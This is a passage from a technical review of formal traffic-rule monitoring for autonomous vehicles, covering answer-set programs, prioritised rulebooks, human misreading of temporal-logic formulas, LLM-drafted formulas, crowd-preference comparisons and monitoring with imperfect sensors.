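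More importantly, the program treats missing information differently. A premise with ten negated exceptions requires the monitor to establish that all ten are absent, whereas an answer-set program assumes they are absent unless it can derive otherwise. This lets it reach a verdict on incomplete data, but it can be dangerous. In one printed explanation, AUTO-DISCERN concludes that the left lane is clear because "there is no evidence" that it isn't. It would have concluded the same if the camera had missed a cyclist there.

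The choice of predicate determines how a program treats missing information. Troquard and colleagues' program for the care robot has a predicate for "dressed", so without evidence that the user is dressed, the robot treats her as undressed and leaves the curtains closed, unless it has information that she is distressed. If the predicate were "undressed" instead, it would treat her as dressed and open them. A cautious engineer would therefore make the program derive "lane clear" from positive evidence.

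Kothawade and colleagues catalogued 35 driving rules and believe that people don't use many more. They ran the program on hand-annotated scenes from KITTI, a public driving dataset, where it averaged 0.1 to 0.4 seconds per frame, depending on the surroundings. They report that it chose correctly in every case they tried where a machine-learning system had failed, but they don't say how many cases they tried. They argue that the program will always be right if its rules and inputs are right. That is true, but a rule with exceptions is right only if it includes all of them.

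Sartor and colleagues keep exceptions out of the monitor. In their simulation of British junctions, the monitor uses only what a roadside camera could record, and it logs a "potential violation" whenever a vehicle moves through a red light. A separate program, the validator, then checks whether the vehicle was allowed to do so. It excuses an ambulance and marks an ordinary car for a penalty. This keeps the rule short and lets the validator use facts that the camera could not record, such as a medical emergency. The approach suits offline monitoring, but not monitoring a car during a manoeuvre.

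### Rulebooks

If the rules are ranked, nobody has to write an exception for every pair that might conflict. For example, if avoiding injury ranks above staying in the lane, the driver may cross the line to avoid a fallen cyclist, even without a specific exception for cyclists.

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, developed this idea at the self-driving company nuTonomy. In a rulebook, each rule is a function that assigns a violation score to a whole drive, including the movements of everyone else. Zero means full compliance, and higher scores mean worse violations. A speed rule could score 1 for any speeding and 0 otherwise, but once a car had to speed briefly, it would have no reason to slow down. Censi and colleagues prefer to score the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the largest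 excess. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies.

The rulebook also contains a priority order. One drive is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it scores worse, it scores better on some higher-ranked rule. When every rule has its own rank, the better drive is the one that scores better on the highest-ranked rule where the two differ.

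Imagine a car travelling at 12 m/s on a wet road, where it can brake at only 6 m/s². A cyclist falls 10 m ahead. If the car brakes in its lane, it hits the cyclist at 4.9 m/s. A 75 kg cyclist carried along at that speed has about 900 joules of kinetic energy. If the car swerves, it is across the lane line for 1.5 seconds and hits nobody.

| Rule, highest first | Swerves | Stays in lane |
|---|---|---|
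| Harm to people | 0 | 900 J |
| Lane line | 1.5 s | 0 |

The swerve ranks above the collision because it causes less harm, so the lane rule isn't considered. A monitor with only the formula "never cross the line" would flag the swerve and pass the collision. If there were an oncoming motorcyclist, the swerve would also count as harmful and might rank below the collision, and no one would need to write another exception for that case.

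A rulebook compares drives, but a monitor usually has only one to evaluate. Manas and Paschke didn't rank their rules because they only monitored trajectories and didn't generate them. That works if each rule already contains its exceptions. Otherwise the monitor has to check whether the driver had a better option. On a dry road, braking at 8 m/s² would have stopped the car in 9 m, a metre short of the cyclist. That drive scores zero on both rules, so the swerve would not have been justified. The monitor therefore needs a way to generate the alternatives, and its verdict depends on how accurately it estimates the road's grip.

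The ordering of rules can also be partial. Censi and colleagues describe a car facing an obstacle in its lane. The car can squeeze past within its lane or cross the lane boundary to leave more room. If clearance and lane-keeping are not ranked against each other, neither maneuver is better, so the developer may choose either and a monitor should accept both.

Censi and colleagues reported that nuTonomy's software had about 15 rules at the time. They estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore, down to "do not scare farm animals", would take about 200 rules in a dozen priority groups. This is far more than the 35 in AUTO-DISCERN, but still finite, because ranking the rules replaces many of the exceptions that would otherwise be needed.

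### Strict priority or weights?

An engineer could instead multiply each score by a weight and add the results. The next table uses a weight of 1 per joule and 100 per second spent across the line. The table also includes a car that brakes 2 m earlier and hits the cyclist at 0.5 m/s.

| Drive | Harm | Time across line | Strict priority | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swerves | 0 | 1.5 s | best | 150 |
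| Hits the cyclist at 4.9 m/s | 900 J | 0 | worst | 900 |
| Touches the cyclist at 0.5 m/s | 9 J | 0 | middle | 9 |

The weighted sum correctly gives the swerve a lower penalty than the hard collision, but it also gives bumping into the cyclist a lower penalty than crossing a line. A weight of 20 per joule corrects this case, though an impact at 0.3 m/s would still score only about 68, less than the swerve. Whatever the weight, a gentle enough impact will score lower than crossing the line. Halder and colleagues complain more generally that suitable weights depend heavily on the scenario and take a lot of tuning.

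Weighting the rules can also exclude a compromise between them. If three drives have violation scores of (0, 10), (10, 0) and (6, 6) on two rules, no positive weights select the third drive. Strict priority never selects it either, so this is no reason to prefer strict priority to weights.

### When a trivial breach decides

Strict priority has the opposite fault. Halder and colleagues give the example of two drives with costs of [3.005, 100] and [3.006, 2], with the more important rule first. The first drive ranks higher because its cost on that rule is 0.001 lower, although it is far worse on the other rule. Similarly, a rule requiring 1.5 m of clearance from pedestrians might rank above the rule against driving on the wrong side. A car that leaves 1.49 m and stays on its own side would then rank below one that leaves 1.5 m by driving 200 m on the wrong side.

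Halder and colleagues reply by grouping violations into levels of severity. Exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 or 1 km/h might count as the same level, and exceeding it by 10 km/h as a higher one. They apply this to STL rules in a planner that looks for the least bad trajectory when none satisfies every rule. In their example, a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane. Avoiding a collision ranks first, making progress second and staying in lane third:

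| Trajectory | Collision | Progress | Lane | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes and returns to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Passes, does not return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Gets furthest, does not return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stays in lane, makes little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Collides | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The combined score, 32 × collision + 4 × progress + lane, reproduces the strict order exactly, because the lane score never exceeds 3 and so can't outweigh one level of progress. Strict priority over a limited number of levels is therefore a weighted sum with suitable weights. The cyclist example went wrong because energy can take any value, including very small ones.

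The violation scores matter as much as the ranking. Ordinary STL robustness can't distinguish the top two trajectories because they stray equally far from the lane, although only one returns. Halder and colleagues add a term for how long the violation lasts.

Grouping costs into levels can reverse the original order. The trajectory that gets furthest beats the second one in the table on exact progress costs, but if both costs fall into the same level, the lane rule decides and the second trajectory wins. That seems to be an improvement here, but a tiny difference can still decide the order at the edge of a level. If one level ends at a cost of 5, for example, 4.99 and 5.01 fall into different levels.

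In 10,000 random problems with eight rules each, Halder and colleagues found that finer levels brought the result closer to that of exact strict priority. This helps if exact strict priority is the goal, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the levels were meant to stop tiny differences from deciding the outcome. How coarse the levels should be depends on which differences people consider negligible, and that has to be tested against human judgement.

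Grouping also leaves every level of the higher rule above every level of the lower one, so a moderate shortfall in clearance still outweighs any amount of driving on the wrong side. Censi and colleagues allow rules of equal rank to be combined with weights, which helps if the engineer can find weights that work. Another option is to split a rule, ranking "less than 1 m from a pedestrian" above driving on the wrong side and "between 1 and 1.5 m" below it. Driving on the wrong side then counts as worse than leaving 1.49 m, but still better than leaving 0.6 m.

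Censi and colleagues split their collision rule by fault. In a simulation, two vehicles suddenly appear 12 m ahead of a car travelling at 9.5 m/s, one in each lane, and a collision is unavoidable. When all collisions count equally, the car swerves into the opposite lane, because the longer path gives it more room to slow down. When avoiding collisions that are its own fault takes priority, the car stays in its lane and hits the vehicle coming the wrong way, at a higher speed than if it had swerved. Censi and colleagues think safety and liability priorities like this one should be set in national or global regulations after public debate, not chosen by engineers.

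## Checking that the formula says what people meant

Suppose an engineer wants cars to stop within three seconds when a pedestrian is on a crossing. She might leave out an "always" and write a formula that doesn't match her intention. Or she might write exactly what she intended, but pedestrians find three seconds frighteningly late. Software can help her find the first problem, but she can only discover the second by asking people.

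### How well people read temporal logic

Papers often describe temporal logic as easy for people to interpret. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) reviewed 25 papers that made this claim and found that none had tested it on anyone except the authors. They tested the claim on 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods.

Each participant judged 30 STL formulas about a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding stationary opponents. Each formula restricted the team's movements, and the participant had to decide whether every plan that satisfied it would win. They could answer "valid", "invalid" because a permitted plan could lose, or "invalid" because no plan could satisfy the formula.

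The average score was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the formulas were valid, so a person who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants were usually right about valid formulas and usually wrong about formulas that allowed the team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. An engineer who reads a driving rule this way will picture a good drive that passes and approve the rule without checking whether a bad drive would also pass.

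Participants did no better when they saw the formula in English or as a decision tree, so unfamiliar symbols don't explain the low scores. Those familiar with formal methods did slightly better, but they were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

In *STL*, a follow-up with the same short title, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to make people examine formulas more carefully by having some of them draw example routes that satisfied the formula before answering. The 55 participants chose between two answers, so guessing would have scored 50%. Those who drew routes scored 67% if a program rejected their incorrect routes and 66% if it didn't, compared with 62% for those who only read the formula. These differences were not statistically significant, and drawing routes roughly doubled the time people spent. Without the program's feedback, 34% of the routes broke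 the formula they were meant to satisfy.

One participant described a useful approach: "I imagined my robot was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged." For a driving rule, this means looking for the worst drive that still satisfies the formula, such as a lorry travelling at 27 km/h on an empty motorway, which the German traffic-flow formula allows.

### Writing it is harder

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, began their study after hearing a roboticist make a mistake in an introduction to LTL. Neither the speaner nor the rest of the audience noticed it. They gave translation exercises to students on a logic course and to researchers who had some experience of LTL. These are the shares of wrong answers:

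| Task | 57 students (2021) | 29 researchers (2021) | 11 students (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL to English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| English to LTL | 47% | 28% | 47% |

Anyone writing a monitor has to translate English into logic, and even the researchers got more than a quarter of these translations wrong. The most common mistake was leaving out an "always". When reading formulas, many people misunderstood "until". They would take "slow down until the pedestrian reaches the pavement" to allow for a pedestrian who never reaches it, but LTL's "until" requires that she eventually does.

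People did much better when they only had to decide whether one particular trace satisfied a formula. Greenman and colleagues found evidence of a misconception in 82 of 728 such answers, or about 11%. It therefore makes sense to test a draft formula on a few short drives for which the author already knows the right verdict. The engineer with the crossing could use these four:

- Drive A: The crossing stays empty and the car drives through.
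- Drive B: A pedestrian steps onto the crossing after 10 seconds. The car stops 2 seconds later and waits until she has left.
- Drive C: A pedestrian steps onto the crossing after 10 seconds and the car never stops.
- Drive D: A pedestrian is on the crossing for the first 5 seconds and the car never stops.

The table shows the verdicts of five formulas that someone might write, with p for "pedestrian on the crossing" and s for "car stopped".

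| Formula | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G (p → F≤3s s) | pass | pass | flag | flag |
| p → F≤3s s | pass | pass | pass | flag |
| F (p → F≤3s s) | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| G (p ∧ F≤3s s) | flag | flag | flag | flag |
| G (F≤3s s → p) | pass | flag | pass | pass |

Only the formula in the top row gives the right verdict on all four drives. The one below it lacks the "always", so it checks only the first moment of the recording and misses the pedestrian in drive C. The last formula has its arrow reversed, so it flags the car that stopped for the pedestrian and passes both cars that didn't. All five formulas are grammatical, and someone reading quickly could take any of them for the intended rule.

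### Passing because nothing happened

Drive A satisfies the correct formula only because no pedestrian appears, so the rule never requires the car to do anything. Computer scientists call this *vacuous satisfaction*.

Vacuous passes can make a compliance rate meaningless. Suppose a fleet makes 1,000 drives, meets an ambulance on eight of them and fails to make way on six. It has followed the rule on 99.4% of its drives, but on only 25% of those where the rule applied. The same effect hid most violations of the German rule about leaving room for the car behind when changing lanes. A monitor should therefore also report how often a rule's premise was true.

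A vacuous pass can also reveal a fault in the formula. A driver who tailgates for the whole recording never triggers the RSS formula for following distance, although its author would have wanted it to apply.

A formula can even be true of every possible drive. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, asked people who knew temporal logic to formalise requirements. One requirement was that at some time in the first 30 seconds, the vehicle's speed goes over 100 and stays there for 20 seconds. A participant with a background in formal logic wrote:

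F≤30s (speed > 100 → G≤20s (speed > 100))

If the speed is 100 or less at any moment in the first 30 seconds, the arrow makes the bracket true at that moment, which is enough to satisfy "eventually". If the speed stays above 100 for the whole 30 seconds, the bracket is true at the start. The formula therefore always holds, even for a parked car. Replacing the arrow with "and" gives the intended rule. The printed definition of unnecessary braking for German motorways appears to contain the same mistake.

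Dokhanchi and colleagues wrote a program that looks for such faults before anyone runs the monitor. It makes three checks:

- Is the formula always true or never true?
- Does it contain a condition that the other conditions already guarantee?
- Does it contain a part that has no effect on the result?

The program has to account for how predicates depend on each other. A car doing more than 100 is also doing more than 80, so "if speed > 100, then speed > 80" is always true. A program that treated the two predicates as unrelated would miss this. Dokhanchi and colleagues also developed a check that finds test recordings that satisfy a formula vacuously.

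These checks find formulas that nobody could have intended, but they would pass a coherent formula that requires the car to stop within 30 seconds instead of 3.

### Letting the computer choose the examples

The test drives an author writes for a formula check only for mistakes she has thought of. A program can instead generate a drive that satisfies the formula and show it to a person, who judges whether the formula should accept it.

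In *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios*, Reimann, Mansion and colleagues (2024) used such a tool, STL Debugger, while formalising dangerous traffic situations. Their early definition of "danger" seemed reasonable until the tool produced an example in which the two cars were too far apart to affect each other. They replaced it with one based on the RSS distance. The tool can also compare two versions of a formula by generating a drive that satisfies one but not the other.

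They found another fault in formulas such as "the car ahead is slower until danger arises". If a recording begins with the cars already dangerously close, "until" is satisfied at once, whatever the car ahead was doing. They therefore required the cars to be at a safe distance at the start, for 0.6 seconds in their tests. In recordings of German motorways, 99,656 pairs of cars were dangerously close at some point, but only 32,398 of them had a safe interval first, so the condition excludes about two thirds of the pairs. Many of those excluded were probably too close when the drone first recorded them.

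Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, go further and let a program find the formula. The program starts with a large set of candidate formulas. It repeatedly picks two that classify some trace differently, asks the user whether that trace is acceptable, and discards every candidate that conflicts with the user's answer.

In one example, the user wants a robot to deliver each object before picking up another. The program's current guess requires only that a delivery follows each pickup. The program shows the user a trace with two pickups and then a delivery, so the user can judge the guess without reading a formula. The user rejects the trace, and the program drops that guess.

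Roy and Huang tested the program on 36 target formulas. When it compared all the remaining candidates, it found every target, using ten initial traces and an average of 6.2 further questions. Hints in ordinary language, such as "the object should be delivered after a pickup", reduced the number of questions by up to 16%.

A simulated user answered all the questions, though, and never mislabelled a trace. The program permanently discards any formula that disagrees with a label, so a single wrong label eliminates the formula the user wanted. If a person mislabels one trace in 20, the chance of at least one mistake in 16 labels is about 56%. Participants in the stop-sign study sometimes changed their answers when they saw the same pair of drives again, so they would probably have run into this problem. The method also uses a version of LTL without time limits or numerical thresholds, so it could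 learn that a car must stop for a pedestrian but not how soon.

Hurley and colleagues suggest showing people traces that barely satisfy a formula, which a program can find by looking for robustness close to zero. For the crossing, such a trace might show a car that stops after 2.9 seconds. If the engineer wouldn't accept that drive, she should shorten the limit.

When a verdict is surprising, it also helps to know which events caused it. Fionda, Ielo and Ricca (2026) compute two kinds of explanation in *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces*. One is a set of events that guarantees the verdict whatever else happened, and the other is a smallest set of changes that would reverse it. Suppose a monitor flags a car for crossing a red light 12 seconds into a drive. The light being red and the car crossing at that moment together guarantee the verdict, and changing either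 would reverse it. If the explanation instead mentioned a light on a different road, an engineer would know that the predicate for "red light" was wrong.

### Formulas written by language models

Language models can draft formulas from ordinary sentences. TR2MTL (2024) was an early system for traffic rules. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists it among several systems that translate language into temporal logic with a check or a repair loop.

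Ye and colleagues built a much larger test for their system, ReasonSTL. It contains 28,880 pairs of requirements and formulas, in English and Chinese, from six engineering fields, including the car industry. In 73% of the pairs, the translator first has to do a calculation, such as converting "10,000 ft" to 3,048 metres or "half an hour" to 1,800 seconds. ReasonSTL leaves these calculations to ordinary software and uses a language model to interpret the sentence and build the formula. With a fairly small model of 4 billion parameters, it outperformed earlier systems on automatic scores and in human checks.

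The automatic scores measure two different things. *Format accuracy* ignores all the predicates and numbers and asks only whether the operators are in the right places. *Formula accuracy* also requires the right predicates, thresholds and time limits. A system that turns "stay below 50 km/h" into

G (speed < 50)

has the right format. But if the trace records speed in metres per second, the formula allows 180 km/h.

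Formula accuracy would catch this mistake by comparing the answer with a reference formula, but nobody has a reference formula for "do not drive erratically". Ye and colleagues produced most of their test's reference formulas first, by filling in templates, and then had a language model describe each one in the style of an engineer. They also wrote about 200 test requirements by hand, without the templates, and each of these has a reference formula too.

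Zeng and colleagues used a language model for a related task, writing specifications for test scenarios in which another vehicle does something hazardous, such as cutting in, and the ego vehicle has to respond. Each clause names the vehicle whose movement it may change and the vehicles it may take into account. A type checker returns errors to the language model until the draft follows these rules. It would reject a draft in which the ego vehicle braked for a cut-in that hadn't started yet.

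The system produced at least one valid scenario for 11 of 16 types of pre-crash situation. This result depends on the whole process, including the program that generates the vehicles' movements, so it doesn't show how often the model's drafts were right.

A type checker also can't detect a poorly chosen number. Zeng and colleagues trained a driving program on the generated scenarios, and it then failed less often in critical situations. One clause set the required time gap to the vehicle in front, and the size of the improvement depended on that value. A draft formula with a poor value would have been just as well formed.

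Sometimes the original sentence has two meanings, as in "when the gap drops below 20 m, brake within 2 seconds". If "drops below" describes an event, the rule applies only when the gap passes 20 m, so a driver who is already 15 m behind another car when the recording starts doesn't have to brake. If it describes a state, the rule applies for as long as the gap is under 20 m. Each reading gives a different formula, and both are correct translations. Greenman and colleagues had a similar problem with the phrase "Blue will turn on", which some students took to mean that a blue light must first be off. A better language model may detect such ambiguities more often, but the person who wrote the rule still has to say which meaning they intended.

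### Comparing a rulebook with a crowd

Even a perfect translation can express a rule that other people disagree with. Reimann and colleagues defined "truly dangerous" with a formula that was built into all their other formulas for dangerous situations. Every situation those formulas picked out therefore had to meet the definition, which guaranteed the 100% precision they report. A driver who watched the recordings might have found many of those situations ordinary.

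The Reasonable Crowd, a dataset Helou and colleagues published in 2021, offers an independent test. It contains 92 traffic scenarios, each with several trajectories the car could have followed. People compared pairs of trajectories from the same scenario and chose the one they preferred. For one pair, eight people chose the first and two chose the second.

Chang and colleagues combined these votes with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for turning pairwise choices into a ranking. It gives each trajectory a positive score and estimates the share of people who would choose *a* over *b* as:

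score of a / (score of a + score of b)

Scores of 4 and 1 would mean that 80% of people prefer *a*. The trajectory with the higher score counts as the crowd's choice.

They then compared the crowd's choices with those of their rulebook, which has 19 rules in seven groups. One group, called social interpretability, is meant to make the car more predictable to the people around it. Another rule comes close to describing courtesy. If the car is about to pass too near a pedestrian or cyclist and is approaching them faster than a set speed, it must slow down by at least a set amount.

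The test used five of the groups, in this order of priority:

1. Safety-critical rules
2. Rules about keeping to the road and the correct side of it
3. Rules that make traffic safer and smoother
4. Social interpretability
5. Precautions against possible future risks

Chang and colleagues chose this order without using the dataset. The table compares the rulebook with three models that Helou and colleagues had trained on the crowd's answers.

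| Method | Agreement with the crowd |
|---|---|
| Rulebook, default settings | 80.9% |
| Rulebook, tuned thresholds | 81.8% |
| Rulebook, priorities set for each scenario | 86.0% |
| Earlier rulebook with a decision tree | 78.4% |
| Logistic regression | 79.1% |
| Random forest | 82.3% |

The default rulebook, which anyone can read, did about as well as the trained models. Tuning the thresholds added 0.9 percentage points, but results varied by about 2 points between splits of the data, so this gain may be due to chance.

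The rulebook disagreed with the crowd's choice 19% of the time, so it predicts the crowd slightly less well than the median annotator, who agreed with that choice about 84% of the time. The annotator's score may be slightly inflated, because each annotator's own votes presumably helped decide the crowd's choice. Chang and colleagues argue that much of the rulebook's disagreement reflects differences between people. This is fair where the crowd was nearly evenly split, since a few more annotators could have reversed the result. But 84% is not an upper limit, because a program that always sided with the majority would score 100%.

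### What the agreement leaves out

The comparison excluded the rules on progress and passenger comfort because of limitations in the dataset. Chang and colleagues point out that including these rules would not have lowered the score, because they have the lowest priority. That holds as long as the rules only break ties, but people may not always want them ranked last. Chang and colleagues describe a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, which put comfort above staying on the correct side of the road. The comparison can't show whether people would approve of that, or how much they dislike a car that hesitates or brakes jerkily.

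The 86% figure also needs caution because Chang and colleagues calculated it on the same choices they used to order the groups. They kept the safety-critical group at the top and, for each scenario, had a program search the 24 possible orders of the other four groups for the one that agreed best with people's choices. If two orders differ on only one pair of trajectories, and people split six to four on that pair, the program will choose the order that matches the six, and the score will rise even if the split was due to chance.

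Some of the improvement is probably real, because people seem to change their priorities with the situation. An ambulance on an emergency call may drive against the traffic, and a car with weak brakes should leave more room. But there are no annotators to label a new situation while the car is driving. The car would need a rule for recognising the type of situation, and that rule would have to be tested on scenarios that weren't used to write it.

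The 80.9% agreement is also a poor guide to how many false alarms a monitor would raise, because it measures preferences between two drives, and both or neither may be acceptable. Chang and colleagues ran two driving programs in simulation, while a search program varied the conditions to make them fail. In common traffic scenarios without pedestrians, a simple rule-based driver broke at least one rule in 76.6% of runs, and a trained neural network did so in 96.9%. The search makes these rates higher than they would be in ordinary driving. Even so, a monitor that required a car to follow every rule would probably flag many drives that people wouldn't mind.

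### How one definition changed 69 preferences

Chang and colleagues also tested how much the wording of individual rules matters. Their original rule requires the whole car to stay on the correct side of the road, while an alternative version requires only the car's centre to stay there. A car 1.8 m wide that is 0.5 m over the line breaks the original rule but satisfies the alternative, because its centre is still 0.4 m inside its own half of the road.

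This change reversed the rulebook's choice for 69 pairs of trajectories, and agreement with the crowd fell from 81.0% to 79.0%. The effect is large because the rule ranks near the top. When a car no longer breaks it, the choice depends on a lower-ranked rule, such as the one about clearance from other vehicles.

| Change to the definition | Choices reversed | Deciding rule changed | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
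| None | – | – | 81.0% |
| Correct side: car's centre instead of the whole car | 69 | 171 | 79.0% |
| Clearance: front, left and right depend on the car's heading instead of its future path | 23 | 251 | 81.6% |
| Clearance: sum of all intrusions instead of the worst one | 6 | 1 | 80.9% |

The definition based on heading changed the deciding rule in 251 cases but changed which drive the rulebook selected in only 23. This makes little difference to a score like 81%, but it matters if a monitor has to explain why it flagged a car, because the rulebook's choice can match people's even when the deciding rule doesn't match their reasons.

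An engineer could use this kind of test to choose between definitions. The results slightly favour applying the correct-side rule to the whole car, but the differences in clearance are too small to base a choice on.

### Pedestrians who walk towards the car

In the scenario where several pedestrians walk close to the car, the default rulebook ranked an evasive manoeuvre above holding course because it puts clearance above social interpretability. Most people wanted the car to hold its course. Chang and colleagues think this is because the pedestrians had caused the loss of clearance. An abrupt swerve would also have made the car harder to predict.

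For this scenario, the program moved social interpretability above clearance in the priority order, and the rulebook's output then matched people's judgments. But the new order would be a bad general rule for pedestrians, because it would also favour holding course when the car is heading too close to someone standing still.

Chang and colleagues suggest distinguishing between violations that the car starts and those that others start. Censi and colleagues did something similar when they separated collisions by fault. For clearance, a monitor could calculate how much room the car would have left if the pedestrians had stayed where they were two seconds earlier:

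G (clearance < 1.5 m → clearance if pedestrians had stood still ≥ 1.5 m)

Suppose a group walks straight towards the car's path at 1 m/s and ends up 1 m from the car. The gap would have been 3 m if they had stood still, so the monitor does not flag the driver. If the car passes 1 m from someone who never moved, the actual and standing-still gaps are both 1 m, so the monitor flags the driver.

The formula itself has a serious fault. If a child runs towards the road at 3 m/s and the driver carries on and passes 1 m away, the monitor records no violation, because the gap would have been 7 m had the child stood still. A careful driver would have seen the child coming and braked. People's preference for holding course doesn't settle what the car should do here, because they were comparing it with an abrupt manoeuvre, not with gentle braking.

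## Running the monitor on a car with imperfect sensors

A formula that everyone agrees with can still give wrong verdicts in a car, because the monitor has only the car's estimate of its surroundings. Many of the recordings in earlier tests came from drones, which film traffic from above, where road users are rarely hidden from view. A car's sensors work from road level, where a parked van can hide a person.

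### From sensor to alarm

The 2021 version of the German braking rule accepts only a vehicle ahead as a reason for braking hard. Suppose an engineer adds pedestrians:

G (brakes abruptly → (vehicle ahead justifies it ∨ pedestrian near the car's path))

The ego vehicle is travelling at 12 m/s when a woman steps into the road 25 m ahead. It brakes at 3 m/s² and stops after 24 m, a metre short of her. Ten times a second during those four seconds, the software goes through the same steps:

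1. Detection software turns camera images and laser measurements into a list of objects with positions and speeds.
2. The monitor computes the predicates from that list. "Brakes abruptly" is true because the car is braking harder than 2 m/s², and "pedestrian near the car's path" is true if the woman is on the list.
3. The monitor updates the formula. For a simple "always" rule, it only has to remember whether the rule has failed so far.
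4. It reports the verdict.

If the monitor's list of objects leaves the woman out, the monitor reports unjustified braking, although the formula and the driving were both fine. This can happen even if the car braked for her, because the planning software might react to anything with a 30% chance of being a person, while the monitor's list includes only objects above 50%.

A single missed detection breaks an "always" rule. If the detector misses the pedestrian in one frame out of 50, at random, the chance of at least one miss in four seconds (40 frames) is about 55%. The engineer can bridge short gaps by replacing the predicate with "pedestrian near the car's path at some point in the last half second". This won't help if the detector misses her for the whole four seconds because she is wearing dark clothes at night.

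The opposite errors are harder to notice because a monitor that uses the car's own object list can't detect mistakes in that list. If the detector reports a pedestrian who isn't there, the monitor counts the braking as justified. If both the planner and the monitor miss a real pedestrian, the car doesn't brake, so the braking rule has nothing to check and the drive passes.

The behavior of other vehicles can sometimes reveal what the sensors missed. Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning*, wrote logical rules that look for groups of vehicles behaving alike. If several cars change lanes at the same place, away from any junction, the program infers an obstacle there even if the detector found none. If a stream of cars crosses in front of the ego vehicle, the ego vehicle's light is probably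 red. In the CARLA driving simulator, such rules corrected missed obstacles and misread lights. To save computation, the program can apply the rules only when the detector is uncertain. However, the rules work only when other cars are present, and a group can be as small as two, so two drivers who happen to overtake at the same spot might lead the program to infer an obstacle that doesn't exist.

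### Verdicts that have to wait

Suppose the rule after another car cuts in is to recover the safe distance within 3 seconds:

G (another car cuts in → F≤3s safe distance kept)

If the gap is still too short one second after the cut-in, the verdict is inconclusive. If the gap becomes safe after 2.4 seconds, the monitor can report that the driver kept the rule this time. If the gap stays too short for the full 3 seconds, the driver has broken the rule, and nothing that happens later can change that. Because the rule must always hold, the monitor can report a violation at any moment but can't confirm that the driver kept the rule for the whole drive until the drive is over.

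Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *No driver, No Regulation?*, point out that a live monitor has only past and present data and must rely on predictions for anything later. Engineers can avoid waiting for later data by writing backward-looking rules. The German distance rule, for example, can require a safe gap unless a car has cut in during the past 3 seconds. A monitor using this version gives an answer at every moment, but it always reports "pass" for 3 seconds after a cut-in, which other software could mistake for approval. This version can also disagree with the forward-looking one. If the gap is safe 2.4 seconds after a cut-in but too short again from 2.8 seconds onwards, the driver satisfies the forward-looking rule but breaks the backward-looking one.

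A verdict can also be unknown because the sensors can't see everything. If a bus hides part of a crossing, the monitor should treat "pedestrian near the car's path" as unknown. It can sometimes still reach a verdict. For example, if the vehicle ahead is too close, hard braking is justified whether or not a pedestrian is behind the bus. Otherwise the verdict stays unknown, and later observations may not settle it. Assuming there is no pedestrian causes false alarms, while assuming there is one makes any hard braking near a parked bus count as justified.

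The monitor can sometimes report a violation before the 3-second deadline, because the driver can no longer avoid it. For example, 2.9 seconds after a cut-in, two cars might be travelling at 30 m/s with a gap of 3 m, when the safe distance is 11.1 m. Even if the rear car brakes at 10 m/s² for the remaining tenth of a second, the safe distance falls only to about 7.9 m and the gap barely changes.

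### Predicting violations

Gressenbuch and Althoff wanted a car to predict when other drivers would break a rule. Software that forecasts traffic usually assumes that people obey the law, and if the car detects a violation only after it happens, it may be too late to react.

They built one system that runs the monitor on predicted traces, as *MakSafe* does, but only for comparison. In their own method, a neural network takes the last 1.6 seconds of data and, without first predicting a trace, predicts whether the driver will be breaking the rule at each fifth of a second over the next 4 seconds.

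The network's inputs include the robustness of the formula and of each of its predicates, which can indicate the part of the rule that is about to fail. A rule can involve many nearby cars, but the network needs a fixed number of inputs, so the program picks one car. If the rule must hold for every other vehicle, the program picks the one for which the rule's robustness is lowest.

Gressenbuch and Althoff trained and tested the networks on the highD motorway recordings. Violations of the braking rule took up only 0.02% of the time, so a network that never predicted one would have been right 99.98% of the time. They therefore discarded ordinary driving until violations made up 40% of the training examples. They compared the methods using a score that gives more weight to finding real violations than to avoiding false ones.

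| Rule | Direct prediction compared with predicting positions first |
|---|---|
| Safe distance | Better |
| Speed limit | About equal |
| No unnecessary braking | Better up to 2.4 seconds ahead, then worse |

Speeding was the easiest to predict, since a driver who is speeding now will probably still be speeding in 4 seconds. The advantage for safe distance may come from how sensitive that rule is to speed. At 30 m/s, an error of 1 m/s changes the required gap by more than 3 m. The system that predicted positions first was trained to get positions and speeds right in general. Networks that received only the movements of the two cars did worse on average for all three rules, perhaps because those inputs don't include things like the local speed limit.

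A predicted violation is a reason for caution, but recording it as an offence would be unfair. Yu and colleagues also warn that such verdicts are unstable because they change whenever the predictions do.

### Predicates for things that are hard to define

Every method so far needs someone to define the predicates. One alternative is to build them from a *scene graph*, a network of labelled objects joined by relations such as "van 1 is in lane 2" or "the ego vehicle is too close to van 1". *Scene Flow Specifications* (2025) adds a way to track a specific object over time.

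Its main example is a Virginia law against following another vehicle "more closely than is reasonable". A simple rule could flag a car that is too close to a vehicle at two successive moments. But a driver who is briefly too close to a van, changes lanes and is then briefly too close to a different car hasn't followed anyone. With a symbol *e* for one particular vehicle, the rule becomes:

G ¬(too close to e ∧ X too close to e)

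Now the monitor flags only a driver who stays too close to the same vehicle. The new language could express 110 of the 114 sections of Virginia's driving code that apply to autonomous systems, compared with 87 for an earlier language without such symbols. Three research driving systems broke rules of this kind more than 40 times in 30 test runs, including 34 failures to yield at junctions.

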